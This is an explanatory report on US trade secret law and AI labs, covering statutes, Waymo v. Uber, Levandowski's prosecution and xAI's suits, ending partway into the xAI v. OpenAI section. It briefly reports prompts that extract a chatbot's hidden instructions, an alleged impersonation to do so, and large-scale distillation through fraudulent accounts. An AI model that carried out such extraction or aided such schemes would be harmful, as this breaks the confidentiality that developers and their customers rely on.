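# Trade secret law, economic espionage prosecution and the confidentiality of AI labs

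## What makes an AI lab's information a trade secret, and which laws protect it?

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Chemical processes, business plans and source code can all qualify. Unlike a patent, a trade secret requires no application or registration, and it lasts as long as the information stays secret. In the United States, if someone takes a trade secret, its owner can sue under state law or, since 2016, under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act. Taking a trade secret can also be a federal crime under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996.

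AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among them), have strong reasons to prefer secrecy to patents. The law professor Camilla Hrdy lists several in *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025). Patenting an invention can make it public within 18 months, patent examiners reject some software claims as abstract ideas, and a lab would struggle to detect a rival using its patented algorithm in private. Trade secrets can also protect inventions that a company's AI systems produce on their own, whereas a US patent requires a human inventor. According to attorneys in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, companies competing for AI engineers now bring trade secret suits against both rivals and former employees.

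### The definition, tried on four examples

Section 1839 of title 18 of the US Code defines a trade secret for both federal civil suits and prosecutions. The definition covers "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information", on two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

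To be a trade secret under federal law, information must not be generally known to people who could profit from it. Until 2016, the comparison was with "the public", as the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains. A training trick that researchers at every large lab know but nobody has published is therefore probably not a trade secret, even though the public doesn't know it.

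Model weights are the easiest of an AI lab's information to classify as a trade secret. They are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model. The trade secret lawyer Sarah Tishler, in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (2026), thinks that weights "comfortably" meet the definition. The cost of developing a model indicates their value. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation of commercial AI systems, put the cost of training a model in the tens of millions of dollars, and Tishler cites a reported figure of more than $2 billion for developing GPT-5. Publishing weights ends the protection, so Meta cannot claim as secrets the weights it has released for some of its Llama models.

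A training recipe (the data, settings and engineering methods that go into a model) will usually qualify too, but a defendant has more grounds to dispute it, because much of any recipe comes from published papers. Information that someone can readily assemble from public sources is not a trade secret. Graves (2025), in *What Is Ready Ascertainability?*, complains that this requirement is often overlooked in cases about complex technology. A lab would answer that the value lies in its particular combination, and the statutory definition does include compilations. AI may change what counts as readily assembled, and lawyers in Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* expect courts to face the question soon, since a good model might reconstruct in an afternoon what once took a specialist months.

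Knowledge that an experiment failed can be a trade secret. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, counts "knowledge of what does not work" among the things an AI company can protect. If a lab has spent three months and a great deal of computing power learning that a method fails, a rival with that knowledge saves the three months. Potential value is enough under the definition, so the lab need not show that anyone has profited. Proving a violation is difficult, however, because the evidence would be an experiment that the rival never ran.

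Trade secret law does not cover an engineer's general skill. The Justice Department accepts, in guidance that the Congressional Research Service quotes, that the Economic Espionage Act does not reach people who use their "lawfully developed knowledge, skill, or abilities". But the department also argues that someone who memorizes a specific secret and then exploits it has taken it, just as if they had copied a file. An engineer who moves to a competitor may therefore use their skill at rescuing unstable training runs there, but not the exact settings they remember from an unreleased model. Much of what researchers know falls between those two, and Hattingh notes that often only a court argument settles whether something is a trade secret.

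### Reasonable measures

An owner who does not take reasonable steps to keep information secret loses trade secret protection, but courts have not required perfect security. The Congressional Research Service collects the main rulings. In a 2023 case, the federal appeals court in Boston considered whether the company had a confidentiality agreement, what precautions it took, how it disclosed the information, and how far the information had already become public. In a 2013 case about tire-making machines, the appeals court in Cincinnati found that Goodyear had done enough by using a fence, a security checkpoint, confidentiality agreements for visitors and a ban on photographs. The judges added that a company need not withhold information about its machines from employees who need them for their work.

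That last point helps AI labs, where many people need to work with the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the usual controls. Staff get access only when and for as long as they need it, and a dedicated team monitors who uses what and looks for anomalies. Security engineers would want these controls anyway, but they also strengthen the company's case if it later sues. The lawyers Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, expect courts to examine a company's contracts as well as its technical controls, and they describe a claim that failed because the agreement in force no longer required the defendant to limit its use of the information.

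Selling a product to the public makes it harder to prove that information about it is secret. According to Hrdy, courts treat passwords, terms of use and compiled code that outsiders cannot read as evidence that a company tried to protect its secrets. But a company can hardly call its precautions reasonable if a few simple prompts make its chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. Some courts have also held that a software feature is not secret if users can plainly see it and no confidentiality clause binds them.

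### Misappropriation, and what rivals may lawfully do

Trade secret law prohibits misappropriation, which means acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret by improper means or in breach of a duty of confidence. Merely possessing a competitor's idea is not unlawful. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and inducing someone else to break a duty of secrecy. A company that uses a secret is also liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that the secret came from someone who stole it or who owed the owner a duty of secrecy. Without such a link, the second company is not liable. On June 15, 2026, a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI, partly because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate anything, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

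Federal law expressly excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering from improper means. Independent derivation is when a rival works out the same idea alone, and reverse engineering is when it works backward from a finished product to how it was made. Both rules are older than the federal statute. In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp* (1974), the Supreme Court said that trade secret law does not protect against discovery "by fair and honest means". These limits preserve the bargain behind patents. A patent holder can exclude even an honest independent inventor, but in exchange must publish the invention and accept an expiry date. If a company could exclude honest inventors through trade secret law, it would have the same monopoly without meeting either condition.

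Distillation is the hard case for AI. A developer sends an enormous number of queries to an existing model and trains a new model on the answers. Nobody copies a weight file, so the practice resembles buying a machine and taking it apart. The labs dispute this comparison. Tishler recounts Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to extract the abilities of its Claude models. American companies also distill other companies' models. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's.

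As of May 2026, Tishler knew of no published decision that directly addressed distillation. The nearest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), about a website that gave free insurance quotes. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. Although any visitor could look up a single quote, a federal appeals court held that taking so many by machine might be improper. Tishler can easily imagine a court applying that reasoning to distillation.

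The law is unsettled on how far terms of service help a lab. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to build imitation models from their outputs, but Hrdy (2025), in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, doubts that mass-market terms, which no user negotiates, can create a duty of confidence. A breach can still help to show improper means, and some courts have held that anyone who knowingly violates terms of use to get information has by definition used improper means. The lawsuit Hrdy discussed might have tested the point. OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, accused Pathway Medical of impersonating a medical professional and tricking the chatbot into revealing its instructions. But the case against Pathway ended in October 2025, after another company that OpenEvidence was suing bought Pathway. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation considers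 existing law probably inadequate against state-backed extraction on an industrial scale, and a House committee has unanimously advanced a bill aimed at such extraction.

### From the employment contract to the civil courts

A lab's first protection is the confidentiality agreement that new employees sign. The lab can dismiss anyone who breaks it without having to prove anything in court, though the threat of dismissal does not deter someone who has already accepted a job elsewhere. The agreement also creates the duty of confidence that makes a disclosure misappropriation, and it is evidence that the lab took reasonable measures to keep its information secret. It must mention the legal immunity for certain whistleblowers or point to a policy that does. Otherwise, the employer loses some remedies against an employee who signed it.

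A lab can also bring a civil suit for misappropriation. Almost every state has adopted some version of the *Uniform Trade Secrets Act*, a model law that replaced a mix of older legal theories with common definitions of trade secrets and misappropriation. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act borrows heavily from it and leaves state law in place, so a lab can sue under either or both. The lab must file the federal claim within three years of when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

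A lab will usually first want an injunction, a court order that requires or forbids something, such as the use of certain files. A federal judge can grant one against actual or threatened misappropriation, but not simply to stop a person from taking a new job. The judge can also award money, either the owner's actual loss plus any gain to the defendant not counted in that loss, or a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the judge can add up to twice that amount on top of the original award. A defendant could then owe $30 million in all on $10 million of damages, although lawyers often call the extra "double damages". The judge can also award attorney's fees, including against the lab if it sued in bad faith.

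In an emergency, the court can order marshals or other federal officers to seize property before the accused knows about the case. The owner must show, among other things, that the accused has the secret, would evade an ordinary injunction, and would hide or destroy the material if warned. The owner may not take part in the seizure or publicize it in advance. The court must hold a hearing within seven days unless the affected parties agree to wait, and anyone harmed by a wrongful seizure can sue. The most obvious use for an AI lab is to seize a drive of model weights from a departing engineer at the airport, though this would not recover a copy the engineer had already uploaded abroad.

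### The two federal crimes

The last form of protection is criminal prosecution, which the lab does not control. A company can report a theft, but federal prosecutors decide whether to bring charges and must prove them beyond reasonable doubt. The Economic Espionage Act creates two offenses. Theft of trade secrets, under section 1832, covers ordinary commercial theft. Economic espionage, under section 1831, requires that the defendant intend or know that the offense will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent.

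| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Knowingly stealing, copying, sending, receiving or possessing a trade secret without authorization | The same |
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone except the owner | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Economic, strategic, tactical or reputational |
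| State of mind about the benefit | Intent | Intent, or knowledge that the benefit will follow |
| State of mind about harm to the owner | Intent, or knowledge that the owner will suffer injury | No requirement |
| Link to interstate or foreign commerce | Required | No requirement |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine for an individual | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Maximum fine for an organization | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |
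| Senior Justice Department approval for charges | Not needed | Needed |

The fine for either crime can go higher, to twice the gain or loss the offense caused. Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum penalties as the completed crime. They can also be easier to prove, because several appeals courts have held that the information need not be a trade secret if the accused believed it was.

Judges disagree about what a defendant must know to be guilty of a completed theft. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department's position is that a thief need only know that the information belongs to someone else, and need not know the legal definition of a trade secret or the owner's security measures. The appeals court in Cincinnati took much the same view in 2023. But a California trial court, in an economic espionage case against an engineer named Chung, required proof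 that he knew the information was a trade secret. The disagreement could matter a good deal for a failed experiment or a half-remembered setting, but it hardly matters for a file of model weights, which everyone at a lab knows is not public property.

Section 1832 also requires intent to benefit someone economically. A person who takes a secret without that intent has not committed theft of trade secrets, however much the owner loses. An employee who released a lab's documents purely out of principle might therefore avoid this charge but still face a civil suit, which does not require such intent.

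The foreign beneficiary is the difficult element to prove under section 1831. A foreign company counts as an "instrumentality" only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it, so helping a private start-up in Beijing does not automatically qualify. *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions* (Ritti, 2026) reviewed nearly three decades of cases and found that prosecutors have had trouble with the elements that separate this crime from ordinary theft. A July 2026 bill would remove much of that burden. Any organization domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea would count as a foreign instrumentality, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Cornyn, Cotton Introduce Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act* (2026).

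### How this differs from classification

Trade secrets are protected differently from classified information, which the government has formally marked as secret because its disclosure could damage national security. Officials make that decision beforehand, so an employee can see from the marking what is classified. A lab decides for itself what to treat as secret, and its "confidential" label is only evidence that it took a precaution. When the lab sues, or when prosecutors charge someone with a completed theft, they have to convince a court that the information met the legal definition of a trade secret all along. A researcher can therefore break a company rule without misusing a trade secret, and may not learn for years whether the information was one. The Espionage Act, the 1917 law that the government uses against spies and leakers, probably covers a lab's trade secret only if the secret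 is also classified or is "national defense information," the act's own term.

These regimes can be compared on deterrence and legitimacy. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening punishment. It depends on how likely, severe and quick the punishment is, and the maximum sentences in the table show only its severity. Legitimacy means that the people bound by a rule believe it is fair and ought to be obeyed, whether or not they would be caught. Deterrence can help prevent an employee from copying a weight file, because copying leaves traces in the lab's access logs and the employee has some reason to fear detection. A researcher who tells a friend at another lab that a promising method failed has almost no reason to fear detection, so keeping that secret depends mostly on whether the researcher thinks the lab is entitled to it.

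## What happened in Waymo v. Uber, and who paid for it?

*Waymo v. Uber* was a civil suit over trade secrets in self-driving cars. Waymo filed it in February 2017 and settled it a year later, in the first week of the trial. Waymo began as a project inside Google, and in December 2016 Alphabet, Google's parent company, made it a separate subsidiary. Waymo accused the ride-hailing company Uber of using secrets that Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on the project, took when he left. Levandowski went through an arbitration, a bankruptcy and a criminal prosecution over the same events. An AI lab could easily face the same situation, in which a senior engineer copies thousands of files, resigns, and a few months later runs the competing project at a rival.

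### The download and the sale of Otto

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion* (2017), by Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the download. In the summer of 2015, Levandowski told a colleague that it would be nice to start a self-driving car company, and that Uber would be interested in buying the team behind Google's LiDAR. LiDAR is a laser sensor that detects a car's surroundings, and both companies were trying to build their own. On December 11, he installed the software he needed to reach Google's password-protected design files and downloaded more than 14,000 of them, totaling 9.7 gigabytes. On December 14, he attached a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours, and on December 18 he wiped the laptop. In January 2016, he told the same colleague that he planned to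 "replicate" the LiDAR at his new company.

He formed that company, Ottomotto, on January 15 and resigned without notice on January 27. Uber was already negotiating with him. Two weeks before he resigned, an Uber executive wrote in an email that the new company's list of milestones was "a high bar", but said the same of the money Levandowski wanted. Within two days of his resignation, he and Uber were sharing legal advice because they expected a lawsuit. By March, Uber had hired Stroz Friedberg, a digital forensics firm, to examine his files and devices. In August it bought Ottomotto, or Otto for short, for about $680 million and put Levandowski in charge of its self-driving cars.

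Google became suspicious only in the summer of 2016, because so many employees had left to join Levandowski, and one of its forensics engineers discovered the download around October. It had no evidence that Uber was using the files until December 13, when a supplier of circuit boards accidentally sent a Waymo employee an email meant for Uber. The attached drawings showed a board that, according to Waymo, closely resembled its own. Waymo sued ten weeks later.

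### The injunction and the referral to prosecutors

Waymo sued Uber, Ottomotto and Otto Trucking, another company Levandowski had founded, which Uber had not acquired. It did not sue Levandowski. His employment agreements required disputes to go to private arbitration, and Google had already begun arbitration against him in October 2016. Uber argued that the suit belonged in arbitration too. Fortune's *Judge Calls For Criminal Probe Into Alleged Trade Secrets Theft* (2017) reported that Alsup rejected that argument. The case therefore stayed in open court.

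On May 11, 2017, Alsup granted Waymo a preliminary injunction, though a narrow one. He found compelling evidence that Levandowski had taken the files, and thought that Uber knew or should have known it when it hired him. Uber's offer letter to a former Waymo manager forbade him to bring in other companies' confidential information, but Uber could show nothing similar for Levandowski. The injunction required Uber to:

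- keep Levandowski away from all LiDAR work;
- use its full authority to make him return the files;
- account under oath for everyone who had seen or heard any of their contents;
- let Waymo's lawyers and an expert inspect its LiDAR work.

The first requirement changed little for Uber, which had just voluntarily taken Levandowski off LiDAR. Alsup refused to make Uber stop using any of the alleged secrets, partly because he thought Waymo had overreached. Waymo claimed 121 secrets, and Alsup dismissed the first on its list as "Optics 101", a principle that any engineer in the field would know. He gave more weight to two features of Uber's circuit boards that matched Waymo's. Uber had no credible explanation for how its engineers had arrived at one of them.

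The same day, Alsup (2017) also referred the case to federal prosecutors in *Order of Referral to United States Attorney*. In a single paragraph, he asked them to investigate possible theft of trade secrets and took no position on whether they should bring charges. Prosecutors can investigate without a referral, and judges in civil cases rarely make one. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, an intellectual property scholar at Stanford Law School, called the referral "highly unusual".

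Levandowski had been invoking his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination since March, before the referral, and he refused to answer most questions or hand over most documents. Waymo therefore could not get evidence from the one person who certainly knew what he had done with the files. Uber eventually fired him, partly because he would not let it inspect two personal laptops he had used for work.

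### Why use was hard to prove

In the same court's *Order re Motions for Partial Summary Judgment and Motion to Strike* (2017), Alsup held that Waymo had to prove that each company had itself misappropriated a secret, not just that Levandowski had taken the files. He reasoned that Waymo had avoided arbitration by not suing Levandowski, so it could not now treat a defendant as a stand-in for him. Alsup therefore ruled for Otto Trucking, a holding company that owned trucks with another manufacturer's sensors and had never developed LiDAR.

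A month before the trial, Alsup drafted the court's *Penultimate Jury Instructions on Trade Secret Misappropriation*. To win damages for any one secret, Waymo would have to prove all of the following:

1. The information was a trade secret at the time of the alleged misappropriation.
2. Uber improperly acquired it, and then used or disclosed it.
3. Uber unjustly enriched itself by doing so, for example by saving development time.
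4. The use or disclosure was a substantial factor in that enrichment.

The jurors had to find that Uber had actually used Waymo's secrets, and could not simply assume that engineers who had moved from Waymo to Uber had drawn on them. Use did not require copying, so studying a stolen design while working on a different one would count. If, for example, Levandowski had opened a Google schematic at home one evening, and the next morning had steered Uber's engineers away from an approach that Google had found useless, Uber would have used the secret without any trace of the file on its servers. Uber's searches of its servers had found none of the 14,000 files, which is consistent both with this kind of use and with Uber's innocence. In May, Alsup had called such misuse potentially "virtually untraceable".

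The statutes did not require Waymo to prove that Uber had used its secrets, and both sides agreed that improper acquisition alone can justify damages. But Waymo had never told Uber that it would seek damages on that basis. Alsup ruled that it was too late to start in the court's *Order re Jury Instruction on Damages Based Only on Acquisition*, issued on January 18, 2018. He saw the idea as a fallback from Waymo's original position, which was to vehemently accuse Uber of using stolen secrets to jump-start its program. Uber contended that months of inspections had turned up little or no such use.

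By then the case was much smaller. Waymo had given up its patent claims, and only eight of the 121 secrets remained. Alsup had thrown out a ninth in November 2017, saying it was too broad. He also excluded Waymo's damages expert, whose analysis he called "junk science" with no coherent method beyond "grade-school arithmetic", according to Courthouse News. Lincoln Daily News's *U.S. judge deals setback to Waymo damage claim in Uber* put the claim at about $1.9 billion. The download also looked less suspicious than it had at first, because one of Waymo's own engineers had told its lawyers that the files were "low-value" and that engineers regularly downloaded the whole repository. Waymo disclosed this only under a court order.

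The court's *Omnibus Order on Extent to Which Accusations re Uber's Litigation Misconduct* (2018) describes Uber's own failure to disclose information on time. In March 2016, Levandowski had told Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, that he had five discs of Google information. By Uber's account, Kalanick told him not to bring any of it to Uber, and Levandowski later reported that he had destroyed the discs. Uber kept this from Waymo until June 2017, more than two months after a court deadline for such disclosures. Uber said it had thought the information was legally privileged. Alsup called that carelessness "suspiciously convenient" and planned to tell the jurors about the late disclosure and let them hold it against Uber.

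Late evidence also delayed the trial twice. Twelve days before the first trial date, Uber reported finding about 15,000 of Levandowski's emails and 85 gigabytes of his other documents. In November, federal prosecutors wrote to Alsup about Richard Jacobs, a former Uber employee whom they had interviewed in a criminal investigation. Jacobs's lawyer had sent Uber a 37-page letter with allegations that ranged from destroying evidence to corporate espionage, and Uber had not given it to Waymo. The civil and criminal cases were therefore linked by more than the referral, since prosecutors also gave the civil court evidence that months of discovery had not produced. Alsup let Waymo use some of this material, but insisted that the trial would be about eight trade secrets and not about Uber's corporate culture.

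### The settlement

The trial opened on Monday, February 5, 2018. The companies settled early that Friday, just before the fifth day of the trial (Korosec, 2018, *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet's Waymo Unit*). Uber gave Alphabet 0.34% of its equity, then worth about $244.8 million (Morris, 2018, *Uber's Waymo Settlement Seen as a Win for New CEO*). Uber also promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its self-driving hardware and software.

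Waymo had sought much more in talks the year before, when it asked for at least $1 billion, an apology and an independent monitor, according to Carrier Management (2018). KQED (2018) reported that Waymo wanted the billion in cash. Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, expressed "regret" but said he did not believe any trade secrets had reached Uber, a question no jury ever decided.

Both companies had reasons to settle. The jury might have found that Uber had not used Waymo's trade secrets and awarded Waymo nothing. Uber was preparing to go public the following year, and another few weeks of testimony about destroyed discs could have hurt the offering.

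### What happened to Levandowski

Google's arbitration against Levandowski and his cofounder, Lior Ron, ended in December 2019. The arbitrators found that the two had competed unfairly, broken their duty of loyalty and breached their contracts, as Dave reported for Reuters. On March 4, 2020, a San Francisco court confirmed the $179 million award against Levandowski. His lawyer told FreightWaves that the arbitration was "not about trade secrets" but about employees leaving for new opportunities. The arbitrators did find that he had misused confidential information, according to Gizmodo's Australian edition. But Google, unlike Waymo in its case against Uber, did not have to struggle with whether a file met the legal definition of a trade secret or whether a rival had used it, because claims for disloyalty and breach of contract do not require proof of either.

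Levandowski filed for bankruptcy the same day, claiming assets of up to $100 million (Roth, 2020, *Ex-Uber engineer ordered to pay Google US$179 million over contract dispute*). He argued that Uber was responsible for the debt. Uber confirmed to Business Insider that it had paid all of Ron's $9.7 million settlement with Google. On the day in April 2016 when Uber agreed to buy Otto, it had signed an indemnification agreement with Levandowski, a promise to cover certain legal liabilities. He sued to make Uber honor it. Uber denied that it owed him anything and accused him of fraud.

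In February 2022, Levandowski, Uber and Google asked the bankruptcy court to approve their *Settlement Agreement* (2022). Uber would pay Google a sum that is redacted in the public copy, and would pay another $2 million into Levandowski's estate for his creditors. Levandowski would still owe Google $25 million, or up to $30 million (about a sixth of the judgment) if his assets sold well, and bankruptcy would not cancel that debt.

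In a separate criminal case, a grand jury charged Levandowski in August 2019, more than two years after Alsup's referral, with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, each with a maximum of 10 years in prison. The local U.S. attorney said in the office's announcement, *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2019), that all of us may change jobs but none of us may "fill our pockets on the way out the door". The indictment named only Levandowski, not Uber or any of its executives.

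Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count, and prosecutors dropped the other 32. The count, described in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, concerned a single internal update tracking the project's progress in late 2015, not the LiDAR designs at the center of the civil case. He admitted that the document was a trade secret, that he had downloaded it intending to benefit himself and Uber, and that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million. Prosecutors did not have to show that Uber gained anything, because the crime depends on the taking and the intent.

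Alsup handled the criminal case too. According to Transport Topics's *Anthony Levandowski Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison*, prosecutors asked for 27 months in prison as a deterrent, and Levandowski asked for home confinement because of COVID-19 infections in prisons. On August 4, 2020, Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay Waymo $756,499.22 in restitution. He called the offense "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", but let Levandowski stay out of prison until the risk from the pandemic subsided. In January 2021, in the last hours of his first term, President Donald Trump pardoned Levandowski, who had not yet served a day. The White House named the investor Peter Thiel among the pardon's supporters. A pardon covers only federal crimes, so Levandowski's private debt to Google remained.

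### The bill

The table lists the known costs and gains, using the terms of the 2022 bankruptcy settlement as the parties filed them. It leaves out legal fees, which must have been very large.

| Party | Paid or lost | Received or avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Shares worth about $245 million; $9.7 million for Ron; an undisclosed sum to Google; $2 million to Levandowski's estate; the head of its self-driving program | No verdict, no admission that it used secrets, no monitor, no criminal charge in the case |
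| Levandowski | $25 million to $30 million to Google; a $95,000 fine and $756,499 in restitution, as ordered; his job; bankruptcy | No time in prison; relief from most of a $179 million judgment |
| Ron | Nothing toward his settlement, which Uber paid | Kept his job at Uber |
| Alphabet, with Google and Waymo | Most of its original claims | About $280 million in shares and money owed, plus Uber's undisclosed payment; a promise not to use Waymo's information |

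The case can be read as proof that trade secret law has force. Eleven weeks after Waymo sued, a court order barred Uber's most prized engineer from working on the technology it had hired him for and let Waymo's lawyers inspect its designs. Uber later gave up equity worth more than a third of what it had paid for Otto. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2020) took Levandowski's prosecution as evidence that the Justice Department was pursuing trade secret theft more actively. His bankruptcy and prison sentence would alarm an engineer who is thinking of copying files, and that engineer could not count on a presidential pardon like his.

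The other reading is that Uber, a powerful defendant, escaped most of what it deserved. It paid about a quarter of what Waymo had asked for in settlement talks and about an eighth of the damages Waymo claimed. Industry observers thought the result was close to the best Uber could have hoped for, according to Morris, and Gizmodo called the payment "a relative pittance". The burden also fell unevenly. Uber gave Waymo a third of one percent of its equity, while Levandowski agreed to owe at least a quarter of the fortune he had claimed. He also received the only prison sentence in the affair, but was pardoned after gaining influential supporters.

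The second reading is right about the pardon but less convincing about Uber. It assumes that Uber used the secrets, which nobody proved, and it measures the settlement against a damages figure that Alsup had thrown out as worthless. The $245 million settlement was high if Uber used only a couple of circuit-board features, but low if Levandowski consulted the files every week from his own laptop. Uber's lawyers made the truth harder to find by withholding evidence, but Levandowski's silence and Waymo's habit of claiming too much also made it harder. The evidence was strong only for the download, which Google's logs recorded and which led to Levandowski losing his job and being convicted. A year of litigation produced two suspicious resemblances but no finding about what Uber's engineers learned from him.

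## What can an AI company win from an engineer who leaves, or from the rival that hires them?

Like Waymo, AI companies that sue over departing engineers find it hard to prove what the new employer did with their secrets. In 2025, xAI won a broad emergency order against an engineer within days of suing him, but it then lost its suit against OpenAI, which had recruited him. Apple has so far done better against OpenAI, in a case about hardware. Neither xAI nor Apple could forbid its employees to leave for a competitor.

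### Stopping the move itself

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not let a company bar its engineers from joining a rival, though that would be the surest way to keep their knowledge from the rival. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from practicing a lawful profession, trade or business, including non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after they leave. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court struck down a milder clause, which barred an accountant leaving the firm from serving his former clients for 18 months. The court refused to create an exception for narrow restraints.

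Since 2024, California has also treated non-competes as unenforceable no matter where the employee signed them, and it lets employees sue a company that tries to enforce one. Most other states enforce non-competes that their courts consider reasonable. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

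Some employers have tried to get the same result without a contract. Under the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", a court can keep someone out of a new job if doing it without drawing on a former employer's secrets would be practically impossible, even if the employee took no files and intends no harm. The best-known example is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), in which a PepsiCo manager who knew the company's plans for sports drinks accepted a job at Quaker, the owner of Gatorade. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept him from starting for several months. It compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player has joined the other team, playbook in hand, before the big game. An AI lab could make the same argument about a researcher who knows which of its experiments worked.

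That complaint would fail in California. A state appeals court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a dispute between two lock makers over a sales executive. The judges reasoned that the doctrine gives the employer a non-compete agreement after the fact, without the employee's consent or a chance to bargain for more money.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act falls between these two. A federal judge cannot forbid the new job but can put conditions on it. Those conditions must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misappropriate trade secrets and "not merely on the information the person knows". The injunction also may not conflict with a state law that protects the freedom to work, such as section 16600. The act would permit a condition like Judge Alsup's order keeping Levandowski off LiDAR work at Uber.

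California also lets a rival hire a company's staff in large numbers. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, said that OpenAI's hiring of hundreds of Apple employees was not illegal, and that Silicon Valley grew up partly because state law lets people leave for competitors. But if those employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using the documents, he said, "that is a problem for OpenAI".

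A company that loses an engineer can therefore rely only on its confidentiality agreement and trade secret law. Both are much more useful against an engineer who takes files than against one who takes only what they remember.

### xAI v. Li: what a company can get from the engineer

Xuechen Li was a senior engineer at xAI who worked on its chatbot, Grok. In August 2025, xAI sued him, alleging that he had admitted stealing trade secrets about Grok to take to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that he allegedly took xAI's "entire code base". Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reported that the complaint described the allegedly stolen technology as having features superior to ChatGPT's. Li has denied wrongdoing.

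On September 2, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco granted xAI a temporary restraining order, a short-term injunction that lasts until the court can hold a fuller hearing. Li's lawyer had conceded that the court would issue one. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) shows how much a company can get in an emergency. Within three business days, Li had to surrender his personal devices and online accounts for up to two weeks so that examiners could find and remove xAI's information. He had to hand over his passwords, return any xAI material he had on paper, list every place he had ever kept such material, and delete nothing. He also had to answer xAI's written questions under oath within seven days and sit for a deposition, where xAI's lawyers would question him under oath,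 within ten.

The order also restricted Li's new job. Until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information, he could not have any role in generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or communicate about generative AI with any of their employees, suppliers or customers. Read literally, the ban on communicating with customers covered anyone who paid for ChatGPT.

For an AI engineer, such an order comes close to a ban on taking the job. It still differs from a non-compete in two ways. Li could take a post at OpenAI unrelated to generative AI, although there cannot be many of those for someone with his skills. And the restriction depended on the files rather than on what he knew, so it would end once the files were gone. The order's weakness is that xAI had to confirm they were gone, and a company has little reason to hurry when a delay keeps a good engineer away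 from its main rival. The order was due to expire on October 7, which limited that problem unless the court extended the date.

xAI's contract with Li made its case easier. Lin's order protects "Confidential Information" as defined in the agreement Li signed when he joined in February 2024. That category is normally broader than trade secrets, so xAI did not have to show that each file of its code had independent economic value. Apple also used a contract against a former employee, a Mr. Liu who is not the defendant in its OpenAI case. He settled by returning Apple's confidential information and paying damages, according to court papers published by 9to5Mac (2026).

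Li was also under criminal investigation. His lawyer warned that parts of the order might force him to incriminate himself, and said that some of the devices had been seized and Li no longer had them. Lin allowed Li to identify the parts he refused to obey on Fifth Amendment grounds, and asked both sides to argue whether she should compel him anyway. She noted that the bans on using the files and on working in generative AI did not seem to raise this problem. The threat of prosecution can keep the witness who knows most from giving evidence, as Waymo had found with Levandowski.

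No trial has determined whether Li stole anything. Courts grant restraining orders after a preliminary look at the evidence, and the case against him was still open in June 2026. But in practice, xAI quickly got most of what it needed from him. OpenAI has since said that Li never worked there.

### xAI v. OpenAI: why the case against the rival failed

In September 2025, xAI filed a second suit, against OpenAI itself. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI in quick succession that summer. xAI alleged that OpenAI was poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code.

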